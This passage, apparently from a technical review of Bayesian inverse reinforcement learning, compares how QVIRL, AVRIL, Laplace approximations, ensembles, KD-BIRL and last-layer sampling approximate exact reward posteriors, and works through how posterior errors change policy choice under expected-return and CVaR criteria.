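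| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein-1 distance to ValueWalk | 0 | 0.486 ± 0.011 | 1.704 ± 0.007 |
| Log density of the true reward | −2.432 ± 0.013 | −2.437 ± 0.009 | −7.568 ± 0.284 |
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 0.888 ± 0.004 | 0.901 ± 0.004 | 0.521 ± 0.006 |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 0.910 ± 0.003 | 0.913 ± 0.003 | 0.727 ± 0.005 |
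| Total variation from ValueWalk's predicted policy | 0 | 0.207 ± 0.003 | 0.250 ± 0.004 |

The figures after ± are standard errors over the 100 grids. The paper doesn't define the first two measures in detail, but their size suggests that they are averages over single squares. If so, they leave out the correlations between rewards.

QVIRL is closer than AVRIL to the reference on every measure. Its log density matches ValueWalk's to within the noise, although kernel density estimation may have lowered ValueWalk's score slightly. ValueWalk's distance is 0 because it is compared with itself, so it doesn't measure sampling noise. Two independent sets of 5,000 draws from distributions this wide would differ by a little under 0.1, and correlated samples would differ by more. A second ValueWalk run on each grid would have shown how much of QVIRL's distance of 0.486 is noise.

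QVIRL is least accurate on the predicted policy. Its total variation of 0.207 is equivalent to changing the probability of one of two actions from 50% to about 71%. With $\beta=2$, an error of only 0.44 in the difference between two known Q-values would cause this change. AVRIL's total variation of 0.250 is not much worse, although the policies derived from the two methods earn very different returns.

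### What the prior alone would score

Bajgar and colleagues don't report how well the prior would do if a method ignored the demonstrations and returned it unchanged. Because the prior matches the distribution that generated the rewards, some of its scores follow directly. Its 90% interval runs from −5.9 to 3.9 and contains 90% of the true rewards. Its average log density is

$$-\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\cdot 3^2)\approx-2.52.$$

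The paper gives the prior as $\mathcal N(-1,3)$, and these scores confirm that 3 is the standard deviation. If 3 were the variance, the prior would score −1.97, and ValueWalk's posterior would score much worse than the prior.

ValueWalk therefore improves on the prior by less than 0.1 nats per square. If the posteriors were normal and the gain were the same on every square, each standard deviation would fall by only about 8%, from 3 to 2.75. The gain is probably real, because chance variation in 6,400 true rewards would move the prior's score by only about 0.009 nats.

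A small gain is unsurprising because at most 25 demonstrated steps leave most of the 64 squares unvisited. About 12 of the squares are terminal. If a demonstration starts in one of them and ends after one action, that action provides no information, because every action there has the same Q-value.

QVIRL's coverage of 90.1% is weak evidence of accuracy, since returning the prior would have scored 90%. Its gain of 0.08 nats in log density is better evidence that it learned from the demonstrations. Separate results for visited and unvisited squares would be more informative, because much of the average comes from good scores on squares where there was nothing to learn.

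The log densities also limit the prior's distance from the reference. By Talagrand's inequality, a distribution's Wasserstein distance from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where the KL divergence is from that distribution to the normal. If ValueWalk's gain is a fair estimate of the average divergence from posterior to prior, the prior's average distance from the reference is at most $3\sqrt{2\times0.086}\approx1.24$. If all the information concerned 25 squares, the limit would be 0.78.

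AVRIL's distance of 1.704 is well above 1.24, so on this measure ignoring the demonstrations would probably have been better than running AVRIL. The divergence would have to be almost twice the estimate to raise the limit to 1.704. The result is hard to reconcile with the tuning, because a low $\lambda$ returns AVRIL to the prior, and a search that included low enough values should have found a shorter distance. Either the search didn't go that low or the published distance isn't an average over single squares.

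The missing baseline matters for QVIRL too. Its distance of 0.486 is much better than AVRIL's, but we don't know how much it improves on doing no inference, because the prior's distance could be anywhere up to 1.24.

### How AVRIL failed

AVRIL's 90% intervals contained 52% of the true rewards. Coverage would also be 52% if every distribution had the correct centre and a standard deviation 43% of the correct size, but the average log density would then be about −3.8. AVRIL's was −7.6, so its errors must be much worse in some squares than in others.

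One combination that reproduces both figures is a standard deviation of 0.66 in 62% of the squares and an unchanged prior in the rest. Coverage is then about 28% in the first group and 90% in the second. The first group dominates the log density because a true reward several standard deviations from the centre gets an extremely low density. This resembles the three-by-three test, where AVRIL's variance collapsed in only some of the squares.

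Narrowness explains only part of AVRIL's error. If its distributions had the same centres as the reference and were only narrower, an average coverage of 52% would put them at most about 1.36 from the reference in Wasserstein distance. The reported distance was 1.704, which implies that many of the centres were wrong too. Bajgar and colleagues saw this in their plots of individual squares, where AVRIL's means were too close to the prior.

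### Why the reference covers only 88.8%

ValueWalk's 90% intervals contained 88.8% of the true rewards, three standard errors below 90%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

One possible cause is that the prior doesn't account for the unusually high rewards of terminal squares. This mismatch wouldn't change the average coverage if the posterior stayed at the prior, because the rewards of all squares taken together still follow the prior. It can lower coverage only by affecting what the learner infers from the demonstrations. For example, the learner may underestimate a terminal goal's reward and then explain a route towards the goal by inferring low rewards elsewhere.

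The sampler could also have lowered coverage, because the softmax that Bajgar and colleagues used in ValueWalk makes the implied rewards too high. A constant error would have to be about 0.27 posterior standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 units of reward, to reduce coverage from 90% to 88.8%. With five actions and a sharpness of 1, the softmax error gets about that large only in the worst case, so the sharpness would have to be below 1 for this error to explain the whole shortfall.

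Too few effective samples would have the same effect, because an interval estimated from a small number of draws is slightly too narrow on average. About 150 independent draws would produce 88.8%, which would mean that each run of 5,000 correlated samples was equivalent to only 3% as many independent ones. This remains possible because the published convergence statistics cover only the nine-state grid.

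Repeating the test with terminal squares independent of their rewards would separate these explanations. If coverage rose to 90%, the cause would be the mismatched prior. If it didn't, the sampler would need checking, and the other comparisons with it would be less certain. QVIRL's coverage is closer to 90% than ValueWalk's, but this doesn't mean it is more accurate, because the mismatch affects both methods and QVIRL's loss adds width that could offset it.

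### Limits and independent evidence

All four people who developed ValueWalk are among the five who developed QVIRL and ran this test. Bajgar and colleagues presented the work at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2026, but the checks of the individual approximations are in supplementary material that may not have been peer reviewed. No other group seems to have replicated the test, or to have compared QVIRL or AVRIL with MCMC samples in 2025 or 2026.

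The AVRIL results in the table are for the modified version, which uses transition probabilities, so they may not carry over to Chan and van der Schaar's original method.

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) extends AVRIL to learn from comparisons, ratings and emergency stops as well as demonstrations. It keeps a normal distribution for each reward and a single Q-function, and puts separate weights on the prior term and the term that links rewards to Q-values. If the linking term has AVRIL's form, the ratio of these weights replaces $L$ in the earlier variance formula. But comparisons and ratings depend directly on the sampled rewards in MAVRL, so they can change the variance in a way that AVRIL's demonstrations can't. Baur and colleagues report better policies and useful uncertainty estimates, which makes a comparison with exact samples worthwhile.

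The gridworld test used one prior, one grid size and very few demonstrations, and the learner used the true $\beta$. In a separate experiment, Bajgar and colleagues trained QVIRL with correct and incorrect values of $\beta$ on 30 random seeds. They measured the difference between the probabilities that QVIRL and the expert gave to the best action. With few demonstrations, QVIRL did best when the assumed $\beta$ implied a less reliable expert than the real one. The choice of $\beta$ mattered more as the number of demonstrations grew.

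A wrong $\beta$ could help because it offsets an approximation error or because of the measure used. Exact inference with the correct model gives the best expected log probability, but not necessarily the smallest difference in the probability of the best action. Running ValueWalk with the same values of $\beta$ would distinguish the two explanations.

### Held-out actions where no reference exists

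There is no reference posterior for Lunar Lander, the motorway simulation Highway, or the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders, so Bajgar and colleagues measured the log likelihood of expert actions that the methods hadn't seen. On Lunar Lander and Highway, QVIRL scored high after a single demonstration, while the other methods overfitted at first and caught up with more data. Bajgar and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign of a better posterior.

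Held-out likelihood is good for detecting overconfident action predictions. A method that gives almost no probability to actions the expert often takes will score very low. But a high score doesn't mean that the reward posterior is accurate.

Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, give an example from linear regression in which the model assumed constant noise but the noise in the data varied. The exact posterior's 95% interval for the slope was 0.63 to 1.07. A close approximation gave nearly the same posterior, but widening it increased the held-out likelihood because the predictions then covered more of the noisy data. The version with the highest held-out likelihood had an interval of −0.29 to 1.99, so a user who chose it would no longer conclude that the slope differed from zero. Deshpande and colleagues also found that higher likelihood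 can accompany a worse posterior when the model is correct.

The same could happen on the control tasks, where the neural network may be unable to represent the expert's Q-function and a wider posterior could compensate. QVIRL also has an advantage on this measure because it trains on the averaged probability of the expert's actions.

QVIRL has a further advantage in the Atari comparison because its score averages over uncertain Q-values, while the other methods' scores come from a single set of Q-values or network outputs.

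| Method | Pong | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | −14.81 ± 0.49 | −18.67 ± 0.05 |
| IQ-Learn, a method that learns one Q-function | −12.43 ± 2.27 | −8.99 ± 1.79 |
| AVRIL | −8.79 ± 3.80 | −18.62 ± 0.07 |
| QVIRL | −2.09 ± 0.12 | −5.19 ± 1.04 |

QVIRL has by far the best scores, but they are still poor. Both games have six actions in the standard setup, so giving every action equal probability would score $\ln(1/6)=-1.79$. If the table gives averages per action, which seems likely from the size of the numbers, all four methods did worse than that. Dividing behavioural cloning's outputs by a very large constant would make its action probabilities almost equal and raise its score to about −1.79, ahead of QVIRL, without any reward posterior.

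A policy can play well even when the predictions score poorly. QVIRL averaged 19.7 points on Pong, where the maximum is 21. When an expert chooses almost randomly between actions of nearly equal value, its choices are hard to predict, but its score is easy to match.

Even a perfect score on held-out actions would leave much of the posterior untested. The held-out states come from the expert's trajectories, so they contain little evidence about places the expert avoids, where uncertainty matters most to a cautious user. On Lunar Lander and Highway, training adjusts the prior's scale and smoothness along with the posterior, and the user must choose the weight on the prior term, which Bayes' rule fixes in the gridworlds. QVIRL's accuracy on the gridworlds is therefore limited evidence about the width of its posteriors on Lunar Lander and Highway.

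The gridworlds could show how well held-out likelihood substitutes for a direct comparison with ValueWalk. Bajgar and colleagues already have ValueWalk's samples for all 100 grids, and new demonstrations from the simulated experts would take almost no effort to generate. If the methods with the best held-out likelihood were also the closest to ValueWalk, the scores on Lunar Lander and Highway would be stronger evidence of how closely each method matches the exact posterior.

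## Ensembles, Laplace approximations and kernel density estimates

QVIRL and AVRIL both fit a distribution by optimising an objective. Laplace approximations, ensembles and kernel density methods estimate the posterior's spread in other ways, and a problem with one unknown reward is enough to show how each differs from the exact posterior.

### One reward and one choice

Suppose an expert with $\beta=1$ can take either of two exits. The learner knows that one exit pays 0. The other pays an unknown reward $r$, with a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The expert takes the unknown exit once. The likelihood of this choice is $1/(1+e^{-r})$, so the exact posterior is

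$$p(r|\mathcal D)=\frac{2}{10\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{e^{-r^2/200}}{1+e^{-r}}.$$

The factor of 2 appears because each exit has probability 1/2 when averaged over the prior. This posterior has mean 7.85 and standard deviation 6.2. The choice makes negative rewards unlikely but does little to separate a reward of 5 from one of 15.

The Laplace approximation is a Gaussian centered at the posterior's peak, where the slope of the log posterior is zero. Setting the slope to zero gives $r/100=1/(1+e^{r})$, so the peak is at $r=3.36$. The second derivative there is −0.0425, so the Gaussian's variance is $1/0.0425$ and its standard deviation is 4.85.

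The resulting 90% interval runs from −4.6 to 11.3 and contains 74% of the exact posterior's probability. Nearly all of the missing 26% lies above the interval. The approximation also overstates the probability of negative rewards, giving 24% instead of 5%. Its average over the worst 10% of cases is −5.2, compared with −0.4 for the exact posterior. A cautious user relying on the approximation would therefore be too pessimistic here, even though it has less spread than the exact posterior.

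An error in the posterior mean can also change which exit an agent chooses. Suppose a third exit has a known reward of 5. An agent maximising expected reward would choose the unknown exit under the exact posterior, where its mean reward is 7.85, but the known exit under the Laplace approximation, where the unknown exit's mean is 3.36. Using the approximation would therefore reduce expected reward by 2.85.

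More data of the same kind doesn't bring the Laplace approximation closer to the exact posterior mean. After ten choices of the unknown exit, the exact posterior has mean 9.8 and standard deviation 5.6, while the Laplace approximation gives 5.2 and 4.0, so the means still differ by about 4.5. But if the expert takes each exit five times, both distributions are centred on 0, with standard deviations of 0.66 (exact) and 0.63 (Laplace). Repeating one choice makes the likelihood rise and then level off, but a mixture of choices gives it a peak, which a normal distribution fits well.

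Laplace approximations also capture correlation well, because the curvature includes the interaction between rewards. In the earlier example with two unknown exits, each taken once, the Laplace approximation gives each reward the correct standard deviation of 7.1, while the best independent fit gives about 2. The Laplace approximation is somewhat too narrow on the difference between the two rewards, with a standard deviation of 1.4 instead of 1.8.

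In larger finite decision problems, optimal Q-values are piecewise linear in the rewards, so the slope of the log posterior can jump wherever the optimal policy changes. If the peak falls on such a jump, the second derivative doesn't exist there. If the peak falls just to one side, its curvature describes the posterior only for rewards with the same optimal policy as the peak.

### Where an ensemble's spread comes from

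Members of an ensemble differ because they start from different initial values, train on different resamples of the data, or use different priors.

Ensembles usually vary the starting values, but this produces no spread when every member maximises the same objective and that objective has one optimum. In the one-choice example, the log posterior has a single peak, so every member ends at 3.36. A user who treats disagreement as uncertainty would conclude that the reward is known exactly, however many members the ensemble has.

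The result for the two unknown exits changes if each member maximises only the likelihood, without a prior. The choices depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so gradient ascent brings that difference to 0 in every member and leaves the sum at its starting value. The ensemble therefore has no spread in the difference, which has a standard deviation of 1.8 under the exact posterior. If the starting rewards have a standard deviation of 10, the members' sums have a standard deviation of 14.1, which matches the exact posterior. If the starting standard deviation is 0.1, that of the sums is only 0.14. In directions that the demonstrations don't constrain, the initialisation acts as the prior, although few people choose it for that purpose.

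Starting values are more useful when the posterior has several peaks. In the earlier example with equal peaks at −5 and 5, ensemble members split equally between the peaks have a standard deviation of 5.0, close to the exact 5.1, while a variational fit to one peak has a standard deviation of about 1. But the share of members at each peak depends on how many starting points lead there, which can differ from the peak's share of the posterior. The ensemble also leaves out the width of each peak. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), a tutorial, found in a small example that an ensemble did better than simple variational inference because its members reached different peaks, but its mean and standard deviation clearly differed from those of MCMC.

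Resampling, or bootstrapping, trains each ensemble member on a data set of the original size, drawn with replacement from the demonstrations. With one observed choice, or ten identical ones, every resample is identical and the members still coincide. With five choices of each exit, the number of times the unknown exit appears varies between resamples, and the most probable reward has a standard deviation of about 0.74, compared with 0.66 for the exact posterior. Like the Laplace approximation, bootstrapping therefore works in this example only when the expert's choices vary. It can't produce uncertainty about options that the expert consistently rejects.

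Randomised priors give each ensemble member its own prior mean, drawn from the original prior. In the one-choice example, a member with prior mean $m$ converges to the solution of $r=m+100/(1+e^r)$. In linear models with Gaussian noise, randomised priors give exact posterior samples if the data are also perturbed. This guarantee does not hold for the Boltzmann likelihood, as the following comparison for a very large ensemble shows.

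| Method | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability of a negative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 7.85 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Laplace approximation | 3.36 | 4.85 | 24% |
| Ensemble with one shared prior | 3.36 | 0 | 0% |
| Ensemble with randomised priors | 5.5 | 5.0 | Almost 0% |

Randomised priors recover most of the spread, but too many ensemble members end with low rewards. Half of the members end below 3.36, where the exact posterior has 27% of its probability. A member whose prior mean is −20 ends at 1.3, because a slightly positive reward is enough to explain the choice.

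Monte Carlo dropout is similar to an ensemble but takes less compute. It trains one network and randomly switches off some of its units for each prediction. The spread of the predictions depends on the dropout rate as well as the data. If a reward estimate rests on one weight $w$, and dropout removes that weight 10% of the time and rescales it otherwise, the standard deviation is $|w|/3$ regardless of how many demonstrations were used to learn $w$.

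### How many members an interval needs

The range of a small ensemble contains the true reward less often than a user who ignores the ensemble's size would expect, even if its members are independent draws from the exact posterior. If the model is correct, the true reward is one more draw from the same posterior. All $K+1$ draws are equally likely to be the lowest, and equally likely to be the highest, so the true reward falls within the range of the $K$ members with probability $(K-1)/(K+1)$, which is 67% for five members.

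Another common interval is the mean plus or minus 1.645 sample standard deviations. It would cover 90% if the mean and standard deviation were known exactly, but both are uncertain when the ensemble has few members.

| Members | Covered by the members' range | Covered by mean ± 1.645 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 71% |
| 5 | 67% | 79% |
| 10 | 82% | 85% |
| 20 | 90% | 88% |

The last column assumes a normal posterior. Under that assumption, with five members, an interval of 2.34 sample standard deviations on each side of the ensemble mean covers 90%. This corrected interval is wide, and the correction doesn't help if training has made the members identical, because the interval then has zero width.

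The worst cases are harder to recover. For a normal posterior, the average over the worst 10% lies 1.75 standard deviations below the mean, but the lowest member of an ensemble of five draws lies only 1.16 below the mean on average. A user who plans for the worst member would therefore be too optimistic by about 0.6 standard deviations.

### Ensembles compared with exact sampling

Bajgar and colleagues report Wasserstein and coverage results on the 100 gridworlds only for QVIRL and AVRIL. They also name an ensemble of IQ-Learn models as a baseline, to test whether ensembling alone gives similar benefits, but they don't compare its reward distribution with ValueWalk's samples. Even a perfect ensemble would approximate a somewhat different posterior from ValueWalk's, because IQ-Learn learns a soft Q-function, which assumes an expert who maximises return plus an entropy bonus. A cleaner test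 would train each member to find the most probable reward under ValueWalk's prior and likelihood, once with a shared prior and once with randomised priors.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) made a direct comparison for two neural networks, one that recognises objects in CIFAR-10 images and one that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample all the weights of both networks, spreading the computation over 512 specialised processors. A single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data.

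They compared the averaged predictions from these samples with those of methods that need less computation. Deep ensembles, which are networks trained from different random weights, gave predictions that differed from the exact sampler's but were closer to them than those of standard variational inference. They were about as close as the predictions of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, an MCMC method that uses small batches of data and omits the accept-or-reject step. This ranking fits the example with two peaks, because a neural network's posterior has many separate regions that fit the data well, and an ensemble can reach several of them while a normal approximation describes only one.

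The reference in this comparison is more reliable for predictions than for weights. The convergence statistic $\hat R$ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on the images and 98% on the reviews. It was very large for some weights, which shows that the chains had settled in different regions. A learned reward is a network output, so the results for predictions are the relevant ones. But the classifiers' outputs correspond most closely to the expert's predicted actions, which don't determine the reward posterior.

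Izmailov and colleagues also found that the exact sampler's predictions were surprisingly poor on data that differed from the training set. As in the regression example from Deshpande and colleagues, better predictions don't imply a more accurate posterior.

Two later papers test whether adding uncertainty around each member improves an ensemble. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) combined ensembles with dropout and similar methods, which add some of this uncertainty. On synthetic data and CIFAR images, the combinations gave more accurate posteriors than plain deep ensembles in a number of settings. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) found that plain deep ensembles, once large enough, generally matched or beat ensembles of Bayesian networks on data like the training set.

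The two results are compatible because closeness to a posterior and predictive performance are different measures. Closeness to the posterior is more relevant for reward learning, because the ambiguity in a reward posterior includes the width of each peak, and because demonstrations have already removed most of the uncertainty about the expert's actions in familiar states.

### KD-BIRL's kernel likelihood

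The methods so far approximate a posterior with a fixed likelihood, but *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) changes the likelihood. It considers a learner that has seen experts perform several training tasks, knows the reward function in each, and must infer the reward of a new task from a few demonstrations. For example, earlier doctors might have recorded their treatment goals in clinical notes, while a new doctor has not.

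Let the training data be $m$ triples $(s_j,a_j,R_j)$ of a state, an action and the reward function the expert was pursuing. KD-BIRL estimates the probability of a demonstrated step as

$$\hat p(s,a|R)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{m}K\big((s,a),(s_j,a_j)\big)\,K'(R,R_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}K'(R,R_j)},$$

where $K$ and $K'$ are Gaussian kernels that fall from 1 towards 0 as the distance between their arguments grows. A candidate reward scores well if experts with similar rewards took similar actions in similar states. Multiplying these estimates over the new demonstrations and by the prior gives the posterior, which KD-BIRL samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It needs no planner, because the formula contains no Q-values.

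Mandyam and colleagues object to Q-value likelihoods, arguing that the optimal Q-function is hard to learn from limited demonstrations and that the likelihood may never converge to the true one if a parametric model of the Q-function has the wrong form. The first objection doesn't apply when the transition probabilities are known, because a planner can then compute the Q-values for any candidate reward without demonstrations. The second is reasonable for large problems where a neural network has to represent the Q-function.

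Under the Boltzmann model with known $\beta$ and transitions and a fixed prior, the training tasks contain no information about the new reward. They show how experts turn rewards into actions, which the model already specifies, so the exact posterior does not depend on them. KD-BIRL's training tasks can help only where that model is wrong or incomplete, so its posterior and ValueWalk's approximate different distributions.

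### What the kernel does to the posterior

Smoothing makes each demonstration less informative. The earlier example of a single choice between two exits shows this, assuming unlimited training tasks with rewards drawn from the prior and an action kernel that keeps the two exits apart. Mandyam and colleagues set the bandwidth to the variance of the distances between pairs of training rewards, which gives $K'$ a standard deviation of 8.5 in the form of the kernel that their proof uses. The resulting posterior has a mean of 5.2 and a standard deviation of 8.5, compared with 7.85 and 6.2 for the exact posterior, and the probability of a negative reward is 27% instead of 5%.

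With few training tasks, the estimate has a more serious limitation. In a Gaussian kernel, the squared length of $R$ appears in every term of the numerator and denominator and cancels, so the likelihood depends on $R$ only through its inner products with the differences between training rewards. With $T$ distinct training rewards, the demonstrations can therefore provide information about at most $T-1$ linear combinations of the unknown rewards, and the prior determines the rest.

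This matters for the first experiment, which uses a two-by-two grid. The true rewards of the four squares are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Of the two training rewards that the paper lists, one puts the 1 on the first square and the other puts it on the second. If the training set contains only these two, the likelihood depends only on the difference between the first two squares' rewards, so the posterior for the last two squares' rewards should equal their uniform prior. But Mandyam and colleagues report a posterior concentrated near the true reward. This could be because the training set included other rewards or because the code differs from the formula.

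"Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compares KD-BIRL's posterior with one from the original Bayesian method and two from AVRIL. The original method's samples were also close to the true reward but less concentrated than KD-BIRL's. AVRIL's distribution was nearly uniform for at least one square, even with a prior based on the training rewards. The comparison counts concentration at the true reward as success, but an exact posterior keeps some width, particularly after few demonstrations. If the original method's sampler had converged, its wider distribution was the correct posterior under the Boltzmann model.

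On a five-by-five grid with three other training rewards, KD-BIRL's mean reward correctly led to the top right corner but was wrong in some other squares. Mandyam and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning 25 rewards by kernel density estimation. Another possible cause, suggested by the formula, is that three training rewards provide information about at most two combinations of the 25, or three if the new task's own reward was in the training set.

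Describing the reward with a few features reduces both problems. On a ten-by-ten grid, KD-BIRL recovered the signs and relative sizes of two weights on the agent's coordinates. In a simulated sepsis ward, a separate network compressed 46 patient measurements and the treatment into three features, and the learner had four training tasks. Four training rewards are just enough to inform three weights, if the rewards don't all lie in one plane. With fewer than 1,000 demonstration samples, policies optimal for rewards drawn from KD-BIRL's posterior lost about as much return under the true reward as those from AVRIL, or less.

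This is useful evidence about control, but the score favours narrow posteriors. A distribution concentrated on the true reward would have zero loss, even though an exact posterior would usually have some loss because its draws vary.

### The consistency theorem

Mandyam and colleagues prove that KD-BIRL's posterior is consistent. As the numbers of training samples and new demonstrations both go to infinity, almost all of its probability concentrates on rewards that predict nearly the same behaviour as the true one. They present this as the first such guarantee for a Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning algorithm.

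The conditions are hard to meet. The training rewards must cover the space of possible rewards, which more demonstrations from the same two tasks wouldn't achieve. The bandwidth must also shrink towards zero as the training set grows. As written, the paper's bandwidth rule doesn't ensure this, because it depends on the variance of the distances between training rewards, which approaches a constant. The proof also requires the likelihood to be twice differentiable in the reward, but an optimal expert's behaviour can change abruptly when the reward changes slightly.

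The theorem gives no rate of convergence either. For a standard kernel density estimate, halving the mean squared error takes about 2.4 times as many samples in one dimension and about 150 times as many in 25 dimensions. Consistency is also little evidence of accuracy after 25 demonstrated steps, because two methods that converge to the same set of rewards can give very different uncertainty estimates with limited data.

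### Sampling only the last layer

Bayesian REX, the method in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, makes MCMC fast by sampling only the weights $w$ of a neural network's last layer. It first trains the network to turn observations into a short list of features $\phi(s)$, then freezes those features. The reward is $w^\top\phi(s)$.

The evidence consists of preferences between pairs of trajectories instead of the expert's individual actions. If $\Phi_A$ and $\Phi_B$ are the features summed along trajectories A and B, the probability of preferring A is

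$$\frac{e^{\beta w^\top\Phi_A}}{e^{\beta w^\top\Phi_A}+e^{\beta w^\top\Phi_B}}.$$

Since the sums don't change during sampling, evaluating a new $w$ takes a few multiplications and no planning.

Last-layer sampling produces a posterior over the last layer, conditional on the preferences and one set of features. Even if it is exact, this posterior can be too narrow as a posterior over rewards because it omits uncertainty about the features. With that uncertainty included, the total variance of a reward is its average variance for fixed features plus the variance of its mean across features. Last-layer sampling includes only the first term, and computes it for only one set of features.

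The problem is clearest in unfamiliar states. If the frozen network maps a new kind of hazard to all-zero features, every sampled weight vector gives it a reward of zero. If it maps the hazard to the same features as safe ground, every sample gives the two equal rewards. Drawing more samples or collecting more preferences doesn't change this. Training several feature networks and sampling last-layer weights for each would restore some of the missing variance, subject to the limits of small ensembles.

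### Why convergence checks miss these errors

If the program supplies the kernel likelihood, or a likelihood with frozen features, detailed balance makes the chain target the posterior for that likelihood. Both $\hat R$ and the effective sample size can be perfect even when this target is wrong, because they depend only on the samples. In the example with two exits, a converged sampler for the kernel posterior would give a 27% chance of a negative reward, and a longer run would only estimate that 27% more precisely.

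Comparing two samplers is no better as a check if both use the altered density. PolicyWalk and ValueWalk could be checked against each other because both used the original prior and likelihood.

Detecting an altered target requires comparing the result with the original model. Ramachandran and Amir's check is one such comparison, and it keeps only the prior draws under which a simulated expert makes the observed choice. Here, about 5% of the rewards it kept would be negative, rather than 27%. The equivalent for Bayesian REX would be to use MCMC to sample every weight of a small network under the same preferences. The difference between this full posterior and the last-layer posterior would measure the effect of freezing the features.

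## Which errors change the policy that is chosen

An error in the reward posterior matters to a user only if it changes what they choose. When they are choosing a policy, which errors matter depends on whether they maximise expected return or guard against bad cases.

### Expected return depends only on the mean

For a policy $\pi$, let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times it takes action $a$ in state $s$, so that a visit $t$ steps ahead counts as $\gamma^t$. The policy's return under reward $r$ is the sum of these visit counts multiplied by the rewards:

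$$J_r(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)=d_\pi\cdot r.$$

The visit counts depend on the policy and the transition probabilities but not on the reward. If the posterior has mean $m$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_r(\pi)\big]=d_\pi\cdot m.$$

Two posteriors with the same mean therefore rank all policies the same way. An approximation with half the correct spread, no correlations and no skew still leads to the best policy if its mean is right.

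Ramachandran and Amir proved a version of this result for policy loss, the shortfall from the optimal return at each starting state. They claim that the optimal policy for the mean reward minimises the expected loss for every norm, meaning every standard way of combining the shortfalls into one number, but their proof supports this only when the shortfalls are added up.

A policy that is optimal for the mean reward may not minimize the average largest shortfall across starting states. A counterexample has two starting states, A and B, two actions, $x$ and $y$, and two equally probable reward functions. At A, $x$ falls short by 1 under the first reward function and $y$ by 1.1 under the second. At B, $x$ falls short by 1 under the second and $y$ by 1.1 under the first. There is no shortfall otherwise. Choosing $x$ in both states is optimal for the mean reward, but the largest shortfall is then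 1 under either reward function. Choosing $x$ at A and $y$ at B makes the largest shortfall 1.1 under the first reward function and 0 under the second, an average of 0.55.

The posterior mean is also hard to get right when the approximation has the wrong shape. In the earlier one-choice example, the Laplace approximation's mean was low enough to change which exit looked best.

### What a wrong mean can cost

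Suppose an approximation has mean $m'$ instead of $m$. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under $m$ and $\pi'$ the best under $m'$, with visit counts $d^*$ and $d'$. Since $\pi'$ does at least as well as $\pi^*$ under $m'$, the product $(d^*-d')\cdot m'$ can't be positive. Subtracting it from the regret gives

$$(d^*-d')\cdot m\;\le\;(d^*-d')\cdot(m-m')\;\le\;\frac{2\max|m-m'|}{1-\gamma}.$$

The last step holds because each policy's visit counts add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$.

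With $\gamma=0.9$, errors of 0.5 in the mean rewards can reduce the return by up to 10 units. For example, suppose an agent must choose one of two squares to stay in forever, and their mean rewards are 0.5 and −0.5. If the approximation gives both a mean of 0, the agent may pick the worse square and lose 1 unit on every step, a discounted total of 10.

The middle expression is usually much smaller, because it counts errors only where the two policies' visits differ. If two routes differ only in the square they cross five steps from the start, errors of 0.5 can cause a loss of at most 0.59. An error in a square that neither policy visits causes no loss, however large.

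Errors that amount to potential shaping also cause no regret. In an endless task with $\gamma=0.9$, giving one state a potential of 50 and all the others 0 lowers by 50 the reward for each action that leaves that state and raises by 45 the reward for each action that leads into it. The bound allows a regret of up to 1,000, but the actual regret is zero because shaping changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount. The user can therefore subtract the shaping term that makes the remaining error smallest before applying the bound. Multiplying all the mean rewards by the same positive number also causes no regret.

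As in the earlier task with an exit, adding the same constant to every square's reward can change the chosen policy when some squares end the episode. For the same reason, a method that pulls every mean reward towards the same value can change whether ending the episode looks worthwhile.

### Risk-averse choices

A cautious user might maximise CVaR, the average return over the worst 10% of rewards. If the posterior is normal with mean $m$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a policy's return is also normal, with mean $\mu=d_\pi\cdot m$ and variance $\sigma^2=d_\pi^\top\Sigma\,d_\pi$. The worst 10% of a standard normal lies below −1.2816. Integrating $x\varphi(x)$ up to that point gives $-\varphi(1.2816)=-0.1755$, and dividing by 0.1 gives the average over those cases. Hence

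$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{10\%}=\mu-1.755\,\sigma.$$

The posterior's spread and correlations now affect which policy is chosen. Because visit counts are never negative, positive correlations between rewards along a route always increase the uncertainty about its return.

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a method, called BROIL, for choosing a policy this way. It maximises a weighted average of expected performance and CVaR, with the weight set by how cautious the user is. In a small problem with known transitions, this is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently. The unknowns are the visit counts $d$, which must satisfy linear equations balancing visits into and out of each state. For $N$ reward samples $r_i$, CVaR is the largest value over $z$ of

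$$z-\frac{1}{0.1N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(0,\;z-d\cdot r_i),$$

and extra variables can replace each maximum with linear constraints. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous problems with unknown dynamics by improving a policy through gradient steps. Both methods take the reward distribution as given, so they inherit any error in its spread.

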